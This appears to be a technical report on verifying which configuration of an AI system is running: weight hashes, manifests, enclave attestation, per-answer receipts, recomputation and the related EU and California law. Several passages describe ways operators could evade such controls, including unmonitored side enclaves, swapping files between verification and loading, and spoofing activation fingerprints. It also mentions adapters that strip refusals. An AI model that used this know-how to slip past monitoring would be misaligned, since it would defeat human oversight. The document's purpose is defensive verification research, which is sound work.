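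3. The evidence for P comes from tests of particular configurations.
4. The operator can change parts of the configuration that the weight hash doesn't cover.
5. So a matching weight hash does not show that the live system has P.
6. To show it, attestation must fix every component that could change P, or keep it within limits that the evidence covers.

One counterexample is enough to establish step 5. In the two-by-two example, the matrix has the same hash with or without the unmerged adapter, but the layer refers the disputed claim only when the adapter is absent.

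A matching hash can still be weak evidence that a system is unchanged. Suppose 10 of 100 operators have changed how their systems behave since the test, five by editing the weight file and five in other ways. A hash check exposes the five who edited the file. Of the 95 who pass, five have changed their systems, so the chance that a passing system has been changed is about 5%, down from 10% before the check. But once operators know which check the regulator uses, those who want to hide a change will make it without editing the file. All 100 will then pass, and the chance will be 10% again.

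Step 6 asks for less than the phrase "whole configuration" suggests. Let S be the set of configurations for which the safety evidence establishes P, as in the discussion of worst-case claims, and let E be the set that the attestation leaves open. The verifier can conclude that the live system has P if every member of E is also in S:

E ⊆ S

If the operator attests only a weight hash, E contains every system anyone could build on those weights. The operator can shrink E by attesting more components, or researchers can enlarge S by testing or proving more. Components that cannot affect P may vary freely, but it is hard to know which ones they are. Few people would have guessed that rounding the key-value cache to two bits could nearly halve a model's refusals.

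The worst-case claims that researchers have been able to support all come with limits that a weight hash can't check, so the hash isn't enough for these claims even if they make S very large.

### When the weights are enough

Some verifiers need to check a model's files rather than its outputs. For example, a hospital that downloads an open model wants to know whether anyone altered the files in transit. The developer can't attest the hospital's prompts, because the hospital will write them itself. A hash of the signed files, preferably including the tokenizer and settings files, is the right evidence for this purpose.

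A court may order a company to preserve a model, or two states may agree to keep one in storage without further training. In either case, comparing hashes from two dates shows whether the stored file has changed, regardless of what prompts people gave the model in between. The comparison doesn't rule out that someone trained a copy elsewhere.

Weight hashes are also useful for comparing companies that host the same open model. If two hosts get different scores on the same test, but both attest that they loaded files with the developer's published hash, a customer can rule out a swapped or converted file and look for the cause in the template, the rounding or the decoding settings. A single hash of each host's whole configuration would be less useful, because the two hashes would almost certainly differ and the customer could not tell from them which part of the configuration differed.

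### Operator text and user text

A common objection to the second step is that prompts, demonstrations and retrieved documents are only input. The maker of a calculator can vouch for it without knowing which numbers people will enter, and by the same reasoning, the objection goes, the operator of a model shouldn't have to attest what goes into it.

The objection leaves out the difference between the operator's text and the user's. When the regulator tested the benefits assistant, it varied the claimants' messages but not the standing instruction, so its result covers a range of messages under that one instruction. Claimants know what they wrote, but they can't see the instruction, which applies to all of them. So the attestation has to cover the operator's text, whereas testers can account for the user's text by varying it.

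The operator doesn't have to attest a claimant's input, however much it changes the model's behavior. Suppose a claimant pastes 500 solved examples into a message, each showing an approved claim. In some tasks, that many examples can change a model's answers as much as fine-tuning, but they are still input. If the operator says that the service refers every disputed claim, whatever the claimant writes, the operator has to either include messages like this one in the tests or have the measured program reject very long messages and attest that limit.

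The operator's own software could add the 500 examples to every message, and the template could mark them as the user's words, so the label in the prompt doesn't show where they came from either. A verifier would have to read the serving code to find out.

Sometimes the person who needs protection isn't the user. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European research center whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. Some employees in the personnel department use it to compare job candidates. The employee is the user, but the candidate bears the consequences and cannot see the prompt. For a claim meant to protect candidates, the employee's text should therefore be treated the same way as the operator's.

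An agent that writes its own memory is a harder case because no person chose the text. The model wrote it, perhaps based on a claimant's message or a letter. But the operator decided that the program would save such notes and put them into later prompts, and claimants usually can't see them. This is a good reason to treat memory as the operator's text. The operator can't know its content in advance, but can attest the code that controls what the model may save, how the prompt labels it and whose conversations it enters.

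The last of these is probably the most important. If the program uses notes from a claimant's conversation only in that claimant's later conversations, the 500 pasted examples can affect only the person who pasted them. If all claimants share one memory, the examples may influence decisions about other people, and are part of the configuration for those people. The same applies to an agent that updates its own adapter during use.

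### Components that change too often

Suppose the benefits office adds a circular every working day, revises its standing instruction every two weeks and updates its serving code once a month. That makes nearly 300 new configurations a year, and no regulator could examine each one by hand.

The operator can attest the rule for admitting new text instead of the text itself. For example, the measured program might accept a circular only if the office's legal department has signed it, and a new instruction only if two named reviewers have approved it. The index can then change every day while the attested rule stays the same. E now contains every index the rule allows, so the regulator needs evidence that the service refers disputed claims whichever of them it uses.

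That is a demanding requirement. The clerk who added the memo about the backlog acted in good faith, and the legal department might well have signed it. An admission rule keeps out strangers and unreviewed changes, but an approved text can still have an effect nobody foresaw. The rule probably works better if the operator also fixes the template, since Liu and colleagues found that bad documents did little harm to Gemini's answers when the prompt presented them as evidence. A log of admitted documents would at least let the regulator find the cause afterward.

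European law uses a similar idea. The provider of a high-risk AI system can describe planned changes in advance, and a change that follows the plan does not normally require a new assessment. CERRE's paper shows how such a change can affect another system. In its example, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to raise an alarm when a patient on the ward gets worse. The alarm system sets its thresholds according to the surgical risk scores. The vendor of the risk system then recalibrates it on newer patient data, as its plan allows. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those it was validated on and may perform worse, even though a hash of its entire configuration would still match.

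### Harmless edits and secret prompts

Fixing a typo in the standing instruction changes its hash, just as deleting the rule about disputed claims does. A regulator that required exact matches would spend much of its time on trivial edits and might discourage operators from making improvements.

This is a drawback, but people are not very good at telling which edits are trivial. Anthropic's request for shorter answers in Claude Code seemed harmless in internal testing but lowered the score on a later test. It makes more sense to rerun the tests for P automatically after a mismatch, and to involve a person only if the results change.

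The operator can also have a wider range of configurations tested at the start, so that S is more likely to cover later edits. CERRE describes a similar choice for providers of high-risk systems, who decide how broadly to define their first assessment and so influence who must reassess later.

An operator can attest a commitment to its prompt, H(r ‖ prompt), without publishing the text, which addresses the concern operators may have that their prompts are trade secrets. An auditor who has agreed to keep the prompt secret can still read it.

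California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the largest AI models, provides a precedent. According to the archived copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers may redact trade secrets from the safety documents they have to publish. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

Secret serving code may be a bigger problem than secret prompts. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers whether a company can hide its weights and proprietary software from an auditor. Hiding the weights and the user's input may do little harm, because they are just numbers in a calculation. But inference is complicated, and an auditor who sees only part of the system may be unable to tell whether the program is correct.

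Like a weight hash, a hash of the whole configuration identifies a system without evaluating it. That limitation is no reason to settle for the weight hash, because the larger hash is meant to show that an existing test result applies to the live system.

### Using a model and modifying it in law

Lawmakers have also had to decide when changing an AI model or system creates new duties, and the rules in the European Union and California don't depend on whether the weight files still match.

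The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document it. If the model has "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

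As an indicative criterion, the European Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating the Act's threshold for the most capable models, despite calls from experts and EU governments. If the Commission raised that threshold above 10²⁵, the fallback for those who modify models with systemic risk would presumably rise too.

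Training an ordinary adapter takes far less computation than the criterion's threshold. For a model of a given size, computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack took about 0.06% of the computation used to train their models. The threshold is about 600 times that amount. Training an adapter on the same text would take about as much computation as the attack or less, whether or not the operator merged the adapter afterward. Writing a new standing instruction requires no training.

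Because the criterion is only indicative, an adapter that removed a model's refusals could in principle still make its modifier a provider, because it increased systemic risk. The European Commission bases the threshold on the expectation that a modification of that size will change a model significantly, but the results on small adapters suggest that smaller modifications can do so too. In its *General FAQ*, however, the Commission comes close to treating the threshold as the whole test. It says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, when they exceed a third of the original computation, and that most fine-tuning stays below this.

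When a developer retrains its own model, the weight hash changes, but under the Commission's interpretation of the Act it is still the same model. Everything the original provider does to the model after the main training run starts is part of that model's lifecycle, though the provider has to keep the documentation up to date. It isn't always clear who modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's interface. The Commission considers that control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases, so the provider could be responsible for an adapter that only the customer wanted.

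The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, as opposed to models, fit the argument for attesting the configuration better, because they depend on the system's purpose and whether it still meets the requirements. A provider has to reassess a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

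A prompt alone can create such duties. In another of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and writes a prompt template that makes it rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although it has not technically changed the system it licensed. CERRE also describes a personnel department that uses the vendor's own settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for its shortlist. These changes may alter the risk to applicants without any new code or training data, but CERRE leaves open whether they would count as substantial. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question.

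The Commission has also published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the guidelines treat several systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, and assess designs split across systems as a whole to prevent circumvention. An operator could not avoid the rules by putting the model in one system and the prompts that steer its decisions in another.

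The benefits assistant would probably be high-risk, because access to essential services is on the Act's list of high-risk areas. The duties for these areas, which include human oversight, apply from December 2, 2027. If the first assessment relied on the assistant referring disputed claims to caseworkers, a new instruction or adapter that ended the referrals would probably be a substantial modification. The operator could not defend itself by pointing to a matching weight hash.

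California's SB 53 is narrower. It applies to developers who have used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. That total includes the developer's own later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A company that adds a small adapter or a prompt to someone else's model has not used that much computation itself, so the law does not seem to apply to it.

A developer covered by the law must publish a report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define this phrase, but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides what qualifies. Whether a new adapter or system prompt requires a report therefore depends largely on the developer's own criteria, and the law doesn't rule out criteria that consider only the weights.

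SB 53 defines a "model weight" as a numerical parameter in the model that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. The numbers in an adapter or a learned prefix seem to fit this definition, at least if they count as part of the model, but the words of a prompt do not. The difference could matter because developers must report unauthorized changes to a model's weights that lead to death or injury. That clause would not cover an unauthorized change to a system prompt, like the one xAI reported in May 2025, even if someone were injured as a result. Other clauses might apply, for example if the harm were catastrophic.

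An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a much broader definition. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes SB 53 as its pared-down successor. A version of SB 1047 that a California Assembly committee analyzed defined a "post-training modification" as a change to a model's capabilities by any means, including fine-tuning, giving the model access to tools or data, removing safeguards and combining it with other software. Connecting a document index or switching off a filter could therefore have counted as a modification.

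### Enforcement in the serving process

Some proposals would enforce rules through the serving process instead of checking whether someone has modified the model. In a report written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z suggests requiring every request to pass through access controls, safety filters and audit logs inside a secure enclave. The enclave's attestation would show outsiders that these controls were running, so nobody would have to read users' conversations to enforce the rules.

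In this design, the program records the computation used for each request and regularly adds a summary to a public, tamper-evident log. It sends flagged messages to another private system, which decides how to handle them. Users can gain access with a signature from a separate authorization program or a cryptographic proof of their age, without linking their identity to what they write.

For some properties, this approach removes most of the need to attest the configuration. Suppose that every answer passes through a final step G before anyone acts on it, so that the system's output is

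G(F(W, c, e))

If G(y) has property P for every possible y, the output has P whatever the operator does to the weights, the context or the attachments. At the benefits office, G could be a few lines of ordinary code that send a case to a caseworker if the case record marks the claim as disputed and the model's decision is "reject". The verifier would still need evidence about G, who can change the mark in the case record, and whether decisions can bypass G. But it could ignore adapters, steering vectors, prompts and documents, because S would contain every configuration that ends in G.

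Few properties are simple enough for this. To decide whether advice is harmful, G would have to be a classifier, and classifiers make mistakes, as Kaya's test showed. The error rate also depends on the answers the classifier receives. A new adapter might produce harmful answers in a style that the classifier rarely catches, so test results from one configuration don't necessarily apply to another.

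The verifier also has to make sure that nobody can switch off the controls. Gloria Z considers gaps in the measurement perhaps the most likely way for such a design to fail. She cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service in which the security company Trail of Bits emphasized this problem. A measurement may cover the program but leave out a feature flag, an environment variable or a start-up option that changes what the program does. Even a complete launch measurement may not describe the system an hour later, because an attacker who gained control of the operating system's kernel could replace libraries or edit settings. The attestation shows only which program is running, so somebody still has to review the code to check whether it enforces the policy.

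An operator can also leave the approved process alone and run another one beside it. Gloria Z points out that the same machine could host a second enclave with a different model and no monitoring, and that neither enclave can see the other. Claimants have a fairly good remedy, because their own software can check the attestation and encrypt each message so that only the approved enclave can read it. A treaty that bans certain uses is harder to enforce, because the unapproved enclave may have no outside users to check it. If a data center with 10,000 GPUs hid 1% of its capacity, and each GPU did 10¹⁵ operations a second, the hidden part would perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty the institute has proposed, in less than four months. The verifier would therefore have to account for nearly every chip, using evidence such as power consumption and network traffic as well as attestations.

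## Ways to bind a configuration to an attestation

Several designs narrow the range of configurations consistent with an attestation, so the tests have less to cover. They differ in what they hash, whom the verifier has to trust and how much they cost.

### A serving program that accepts no attachments

One way to deal with adapters, steering vectors and foreign cache entries is to run a program that has no means of accepting them. An ordinary serving program for the small network with hidden neurons might compute

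scores = (W₂ + Δ) σ(W₁x)

and read Δ from an optional file. A closed program computes W₂σ(W₁x), and no Δ appears anywhere in its source code. A verifier who has read the code and matched its measurement therefore knows that no adapter is attached, although nobody has hashed an adapter.

A real server has many more ways to change the model's behavior. The program has to refuse plug-ins, cache entries it didn't compute, start-up options that change what it does, and requests to load adapters or replace weights. The verifier has to trust the hardware vendor and whoever reviewed the code, and the review may well take the most work.

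Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a nearly closed program for a service with one fixed adapter. A cloud company runs the machine, a second party owns the adapter, and a client sends the messages. The program, its libraries and the public base model are in a read-only disk image, which the machine measures at startup along with the kernel and boot settings. The owner checks the attestation before sending the key that decrypts the adapter, and the client checks it before sending a message. Once the program has loaded the adapter, it rejects attempts to load another, and it has no command for changing the adapter's strength.

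In one test, Li and colleagues changed the program but let it report its old name. The measurement no longer matched, so neither the key nor any message left its owner. In another test, they compared the outputs with the adapter switched on, switched off, and loaded with a scale of zero. Switching it off changed the output for all 144 test pairs, and a scale of zero gave exactly the same outputs as no adapter. A correct hash of the adapter file therefore doesn't show that the adapter has any effect.

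The researchers also tested replacing the base weights after the program had verified them but before it loaded them. When the program reopened the file to load the weights, it got the replacement, and all 180 outputs changed. When it used the verified bytes it had kept in memory, all 180 outputs stayed the same. Both versions of the program were safe with the read-only image. Modelwrap closes the same gap between verification and loading for models too large to hold in memory twice.

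The protective service made answers take about 0.9% longer than running the same model in the same enclave without it. This excludes the overhead of the enclave itself, which *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* puts at less than 7%, citing earlier benchmarks. Li and colleagues' model has only 0.6 billion parameters and runs on a CPU, so their figure is weak evidence of the slowdown in a large service on GPUs.

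Even a closed program has to accept text, but the operator can build the standing instruction and the temperature into the image. Every edit then requires a new image, a new reference value and a restart. For the benefits office, this would be practical for an instruction that changes every two weeks, but not for a document index that changes every day.

### A manifest of every component

A manifest allows for more changes to the configuration. The measured program hashes each component when loading it, lists the hashes in the manifest, and then hashes the manifest itself. The hardware includes the manifest's hash in its signed report, together with the verifier's random number. The operator sends the verifier the full manifest, and the verifier checks that its hash matches the signed one and compares each entry with an approved hash.

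Imamura describes two existing mechanisms that could do much of this binding. The first is the Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which can hash files as programs open them, add each hash to a log and fold it into a protected register. A verifier can then check the log against the register. The log would show an adapter loaded from disk hours after startup, but not a steering vector that arrived over the network and went straight into memory, because the vector was never a file.

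The second way comes from confidential containers, which are packaged programs that run inside an enclave. The host supplies the hash of a policy at launch, and the hardware includes this hash in the attestation. Software inside the enclave checks that the policy it received matches the hash, then starts only the containers that the policy lists.

This second approach both reports the list and enforces it, and a manifest needs both. Unless the measured program refuses unlisted components, an adapter could be loaded without appearing in the manifest. Li and colleagues' loader enforces the list for model files by requiring the file names it finds to match the manifest exactly before it checks the hashes.

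As with a closed program, the verifier trusts the hardware vendor and the code review. The method takes little computing time. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, hashing the weights of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took about a minute, once, at startup, and prompts and settings are much smaller. Most of the work is keeping the approved values up to date.

### A manifest for the benefits office

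Suppose the benefits office runs the approved model with this manifest. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters. The launch measurement includes the serving program.

| Entry | Approved value |
|---|---|
| Weights | 7c41 |
| Tokenizer and chat template | 02be |
| Adapters, added vectors and prefixes | none |
| Standing instruction | e95a |
| Document index | 41d0 |
| Output filter | b3f7 |
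| Decoding settings (temperature 0) | 58c2 |
| Numerical format | 16-bit |

The operator now makes four changes, undoing each before the next:

| Change | Weight hash | Launch measurement | Manifest entry that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attaches a new adapter from a separate file | matches | matches | Adapters, added vectors and prefixes |
| Edits the standing instruction | matches | matches | Standing instruction |
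| Adds a circular to the index | matches | matches | Document index |
| Raises the temperature from 0 to 1 | matches | matches | Decoding settings |

The regulator has the full list and not just its hash, so it can retest the assistant after it gets the new adapter or instruction and treat the new circular as routine.

The index entry would fail every working day, so it would be nearly useless as an alarm. The operator could replace the hash of the index with the admission rule described earlier, for instance by listing the legal department's public key. The entry would then stay the same.

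If the server lets each request choose its own temperature, the manifest's temperature entry records only the default. A request could then run at temperature 1 even though every entry matched. To prevent this, the program has to refuse requests that ask for a temperature other than the recorded one.

A manifest the regulator checked on Monday doesn't cover an adapter the operator attached on Tuesday. To address this, the program can either refuse such changes while it is running or produce a new manifest, which the regulator then has to request. A claimant who wants to know how the service reached a particular decision needs evidence about that decision.

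### Receipts for single answers

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a format for such evidence. Tsyrulnikov submitted it as an individual draft in July 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is not a standard, and it expires in January 2027 unless the author renews it.

When the program starts inside the enclave, it generates a signing key and has the hardware include the public half in an attestation. After each answer it signs a receipt, typically smaller than a kilobyte. The receipt contains separate hashes of the model, the request and the response. It also contains a hash of the attestation document and a copy of the enclave's measurements, so a verifier can link the receipt to the hardware attestation.

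The draft defines three ways to compute the model hash:

- **sha256-single** is the hash of a single weight file.
- **sha256-concat** is the hash of all the weight files joined end to end, in the order of their names.
- **sha256-manifest** is the hash of a list with a separate hash for each file, which can include the tokenizer and settings as well as the weights.

Joining files end to end before hashing loses the boundaries between them, so two files that contain 12 and 34 give the same hash as two that contain 1 and 234. The manifest scheme avoids this. It is also the only one of the three that could sensibly cover an unmerged adapter, but only if whoever writes the manifest includes the adapter. If a receipt doesn't state which scheme was used, the verifier can compare the hash with a known value but can't recompute it from the files.

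Tsyrulnikov states that the model hash doesn't prove that the program loaded or ran the hashed files. The verifier has to establish that by examining the attested program and how it loads models. The other two hashes don't prove that the model produced that response for that request, since the program merely reports that the two belong together.

The request hash raises another problem for the benefits office. If the program hashes only the claimant's message, the claimant can recompute the hash, but the standing instruction can change without affecting it. If the program hashes the complete prompt, including the standing instruction, the claimant can't recompute the hash without knowing that instruction. Hashing the message and the instruction separately would solve this.

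The current receipt format has no field for system prompts, retrieved documents, tool results or decoding settings, and none specifically for adapters, steering vectors, prefixes or filters. An operator can't add one, because verifiers must reject any receipt with an entry they don't know. Tsyrulnikov lists the system prompt, retrieved text, tool results and decoding settings as candidates for a later version. If decoding settings were added, a verifier could reject a receipt that states the wrong temperature, but usually couldn't confirm that the program had used the stated one, because answers computed on GPUs are not exactly reproducible in normal operation.

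Two other gaps affect large services in particular. First, the receipt covers only the CPU's enclave, not the GPU, which does most of the computation. Second, an operator can withhold receipts. A public log can show when somebody submitted a receipt but not that one is missing, so a claimant's software would have to refuse any answer that came without a receipt.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a receipt that needs no enclave. The provider, or another party the client trusts, signs a statement linking the request to the answer and adds it to the ordinary response. Guan proposed this in response to a recent audit of unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The audit found 17 such services, used in 187 research papers, and 45.83% of the endpoints it tested failed a check of the model's identity.

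In AEX, the client chooses which fields of its request the signature covers, and can include fields that it left empty. For example, if a client lists the temperature as covered but leaves it empty, and a company between the client and the provider inserts a temperature of 1, the hashes no longer match. An intermediary that the client trusts can change a request openly by signing a receipt that links the old version to the new one. AEX also converts every request to a standard form before hashing, so that 1 and 1.0 count as the same value. A manifest needs the same treatment, or harmless differences in notation will cause mismatches.

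Many services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. AEX folds the hash of each piece into a running value, much as a security chip does with measurements in its register, so deleting, altering or reordering a piece changes the final value.

AEX protects a client from companies between it and the signer, but not from the signer. Guan says that AEX doesn't prove that there were no hidden prompts or hidden retrieval, or that the provider used particular weights. The benefits office's operator could sign every answer correctly and still rewrite the standing instruction behind the interface. The signatures would still be of some use in a dispute, because the operator couldn't plausibly deny having given a particular answer to a particular message.

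### Configurations with secret parts

A verifier would normally need to see a program's code to check it, but many operators won't show theirs. Imamura proposes having two public programs examine the secret code inside enclaves. One compiles the code and certifies that source code with a given hash produces a program with a given measurement. The other audits the source code and certifies the result. The verifier confirms that both certificates contain the same source hash and that the live machine reports the certified measurement. A regulator could request an audit for functions that load adapters and learn whether it found any without reading the code.

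The same method works for other files. An audit program could check that a secret standing instruction contains the rule about disputed claims, and certify the instruction's hash. Imamura's argument that the hashes reveal nothing depends on the hidden material being too unpredictable to guess. A short instruction may be guessable, so the certificate should contain a commitment, H(r ‖ prompt), instead of a plain hash.

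The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* covers more of the configuration at once. It measures the base model and its adapter together, as mentioned earlier. For each answer, the enclave then signs

H(system prompt, input commitment, model measurement, output)

along with the verifier's random number. If the system prompt is secret, its owner publishes a commitment in advance, and the verifier compares the two. Had the benefits office used this design, the edited instruction would have caused a mismatch in the first receipt after the change.

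The system also attests its output filter, which most of the other designs leave out. One model checks each answer for confidential information, and another rewrites the flagged answers. Each model has a signed record of its input and decision.

The signatures added little running time. In one of the system's three test applications, a hardware signature for each operation added between 0.07% and 0.13%, and signing with a key that the enclave generated itself and had the hardware attest once added at most 0.005%. The filter added far more time, taking 8.6 seconds to check an answer, compared with 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to produce one.

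The signed formula has no term for the temperature, the numerical format or added vectors. The measured program has to fix their values or reject them, so this design also depends on someone reading the code.

### Adapters on customers' devices

On phones and similar devices, the manufacturer installs an approved model and wants to stop resellers or owners from running another. The secure part of such a device typically has only 10 to 32 MB of memory, far too little for a language model. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) enlarges this secure memory and checks a few layers at a time.

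They first adjust the weights slightly so that each layer produces a secret pattern, a watermark, in response to certain stored inputs. While the model runs, the secure part regularly copies a few randomly chosen layers, feeds them the stored inputs and looks for the pattern. If the model has M layers, an attacker has altered t of them and each check covers k, the chance that one check misses every altered layer is

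C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 32 layers, 8 of them altered and 4 checked, this is about 30%. After three checks it falls below 3%. If only one layer is altered, each check misses it 87.5% of the time, and the chance of escaping 20 checks is still about 7%.

These checks would not detect an unmerged adapter, since it leaves the copied layers unchanged. In Zhang and colleagues' design, a hypervisor tracks the memory that belongs to the model's program and blocks the model if that memory changes while the model is running, for instance because somebody has added an adapter. The design relies on the operating system to report such changes accurately, which Zhang and colleagues assume it does. That assumption may be reasonable for a phone that passes through a reseller's hands, but not for a data center, where the operator under suspicion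 usually controls the operating system. The design also doesn't restrict prompts or decoding settings.

### When the hardware key leaks

Apart from AEX, all the designs described so far depend on secrets held in hardware or on the hardware's isolation. Listing more components in the attestation does not protect against the physical attacks on attestation keys mentioned earlier.

Having a neutral party host the machines, as Imamura suggests, reduces the risk. Vendors can also revoke hardware and firmware versions that turn out to be vulnerable. Certificates issued under a revoked version then stop verifying, and the operator has to repeat the builds and audits behind them. If the build is reproducible, the new certificate will match the program already running. Otherwise, the operator may have to replace the program too.

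Strict rules about revoked or outdated versions can be hard to apply. Li and colleagues' cloud machine reported that its security version was out of date, so their strict policy rejected it. They had to relax the policy to run their experiments.

### Checking by recomputation

A verifier who has the model can repeat some of the work instead of relying on the operator's hardware. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the operator sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations. Storing all the activations would take too much space, and comparing answers is unreliable because rounding can change them.

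Suppose the last layer produces the four numbers (0.1, 7, −0.3, 5), and the fingerprint keeps the two largest, 7 at position 2 and 5 at position 4. The line y = 9 − x passes through both points, so the operator sends the coefficients 9 and −1. The verifier runs the approved model on the same text and finds its largest values, again at positions 2 and 4. The line gives 7 and 5 there, which match the verifier's values. If an adapter had changed the operator's largest values to 7 at position 2 and 8 at position 3, the operator's line would have been y = 5 + x. That line gives 9 at position 4, which doesn't match the verifier's 5.

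TOPLOC encodes the 128 largest activation values for every 32 new tokens as a polynomial, using whole-number arithmetic. The 128 coefficients take two bytes each, and two more bytes bring the total to 258, compared with about 262,000 bytes to store the full activations for Llama 3.1 8B. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least, and it allows for small differences. Checking is much faster than generating the answer because the verifier can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another.

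Ong and colleagues tested three models and report that the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. It also tolerated differences between GPU types and between attention implementations. The method should also detect an adapter or steering vector if it changes the activations by more than the tolerance.

But the fingerprint doesn't cover how the program picks tokens. For the disputed claim, the scores are (1, 0) whether the program then writes "refer" or "reject", so the verifier can't detect a higher temperature from the activations. A dishonest operator could also write the answer with an unapproved adapter, run the approved model once over the finished text, and send the fingerprint from that second run. The verifier would therefore also have to check that the approved model was likely to choose those tokens.

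Later in 2025, Thinking Machines Lab released software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable. This allows a stricter check but slows the service. If the operator uses such software and commits to the random seed in advance, the verifier can expect the same tokens, and any difference counts as evidence.

Customers of a closed model can't do any of this, because they don't have the weights. The provider might let a neutral party run the check in an enclave, but that again requires trusting the hardware.

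### Parties that trust no common chip

If two rival states have no chip that both trust, they could combine recording with recomputation. A simple device on each of the cluster's network cables would hash all the traffic and send the hashes to the verifier immediately, while the operator kept the data. Later, the verifier would choose some hashes at random. For each one, the operator would have to produce the matching data and declare the configuration that processed it, and a separate set of machines would repeat the computation.

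The recorder only has to copy and hash, so it could be simple enough for engineers from both sides to inspect. Each side could build its own machine for the recomputation and require the two results to agree. The operator would still need assurance that neither machine leaked the model's weights.

A sample can be small if the cheating is extensive. If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier challenges n of them, the chance of missing every false one is

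(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of records are false, a verifier who makes 300 challenges has a 5% chance of missing all the false ones. If only one record in 10,000 is false, the verifier needs about 30,000 challenges to get the same 5% chance. Checking a sample could therefore be enough to enforce a treaty against large-scale use, but not for a claimant who cares about a single decision.

Storage would be expensive. A cluster that exchanges 10 gigabits a second with the outside produces about 108 terabytes a day, and the operator has to keep the data until the verifier can no longer ask for it.

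Adapters, prompts and documents normally reach a cluster over its network, so the record would contain them, and a recomputation without them would give different results. The record would miss anything that was in the cluster before recording began, arrived on a disk or came through a hidden cable. Inspectors would have to search for these, and the verifier would still face the problem of rounding.

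### Coverage by design

In the table, "by effect" means the verifier can detect a change if it alters the recomputed result by more than the tolerance. "In code" means the measured program must fix the component or refuse it.

| Design | Weights | Adapters | Added vectors and prefixes | Operator's prompt and documents | Decoding settings | Serving code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed program | yes | refused | refused | only if built in | only if built in | yes |
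| Enforced manifest | yes | yes | yes | yes, or an admission rule | yes, unless requests can override them | yes |
| AIR receipt | hash only, no proof of use | only if listed with the model | only if listed with the model | only if part of the hashed request | only if part of the hashed request | yes, after checking the attestation |
| AEX receipt | no | no | no | only changes that somebody declares | only if part of the signed request | no |
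| Trusted model environment | yes | yes, with the base model | in code | yes | in code | yes |
| Enclave with one fixed adapter | yes | yes, with its scale | refused | only if built in | yes | yes |
| AttestLLM | sampled layers | if added during operation | no | no | no | partly |
| TOPLOC | by effect | by effect | by effect | by effect | no | by effect |
| Recorded traffic with recomputation | by effect | by effect | by effect | by effect | only with a committed seed | by effect |
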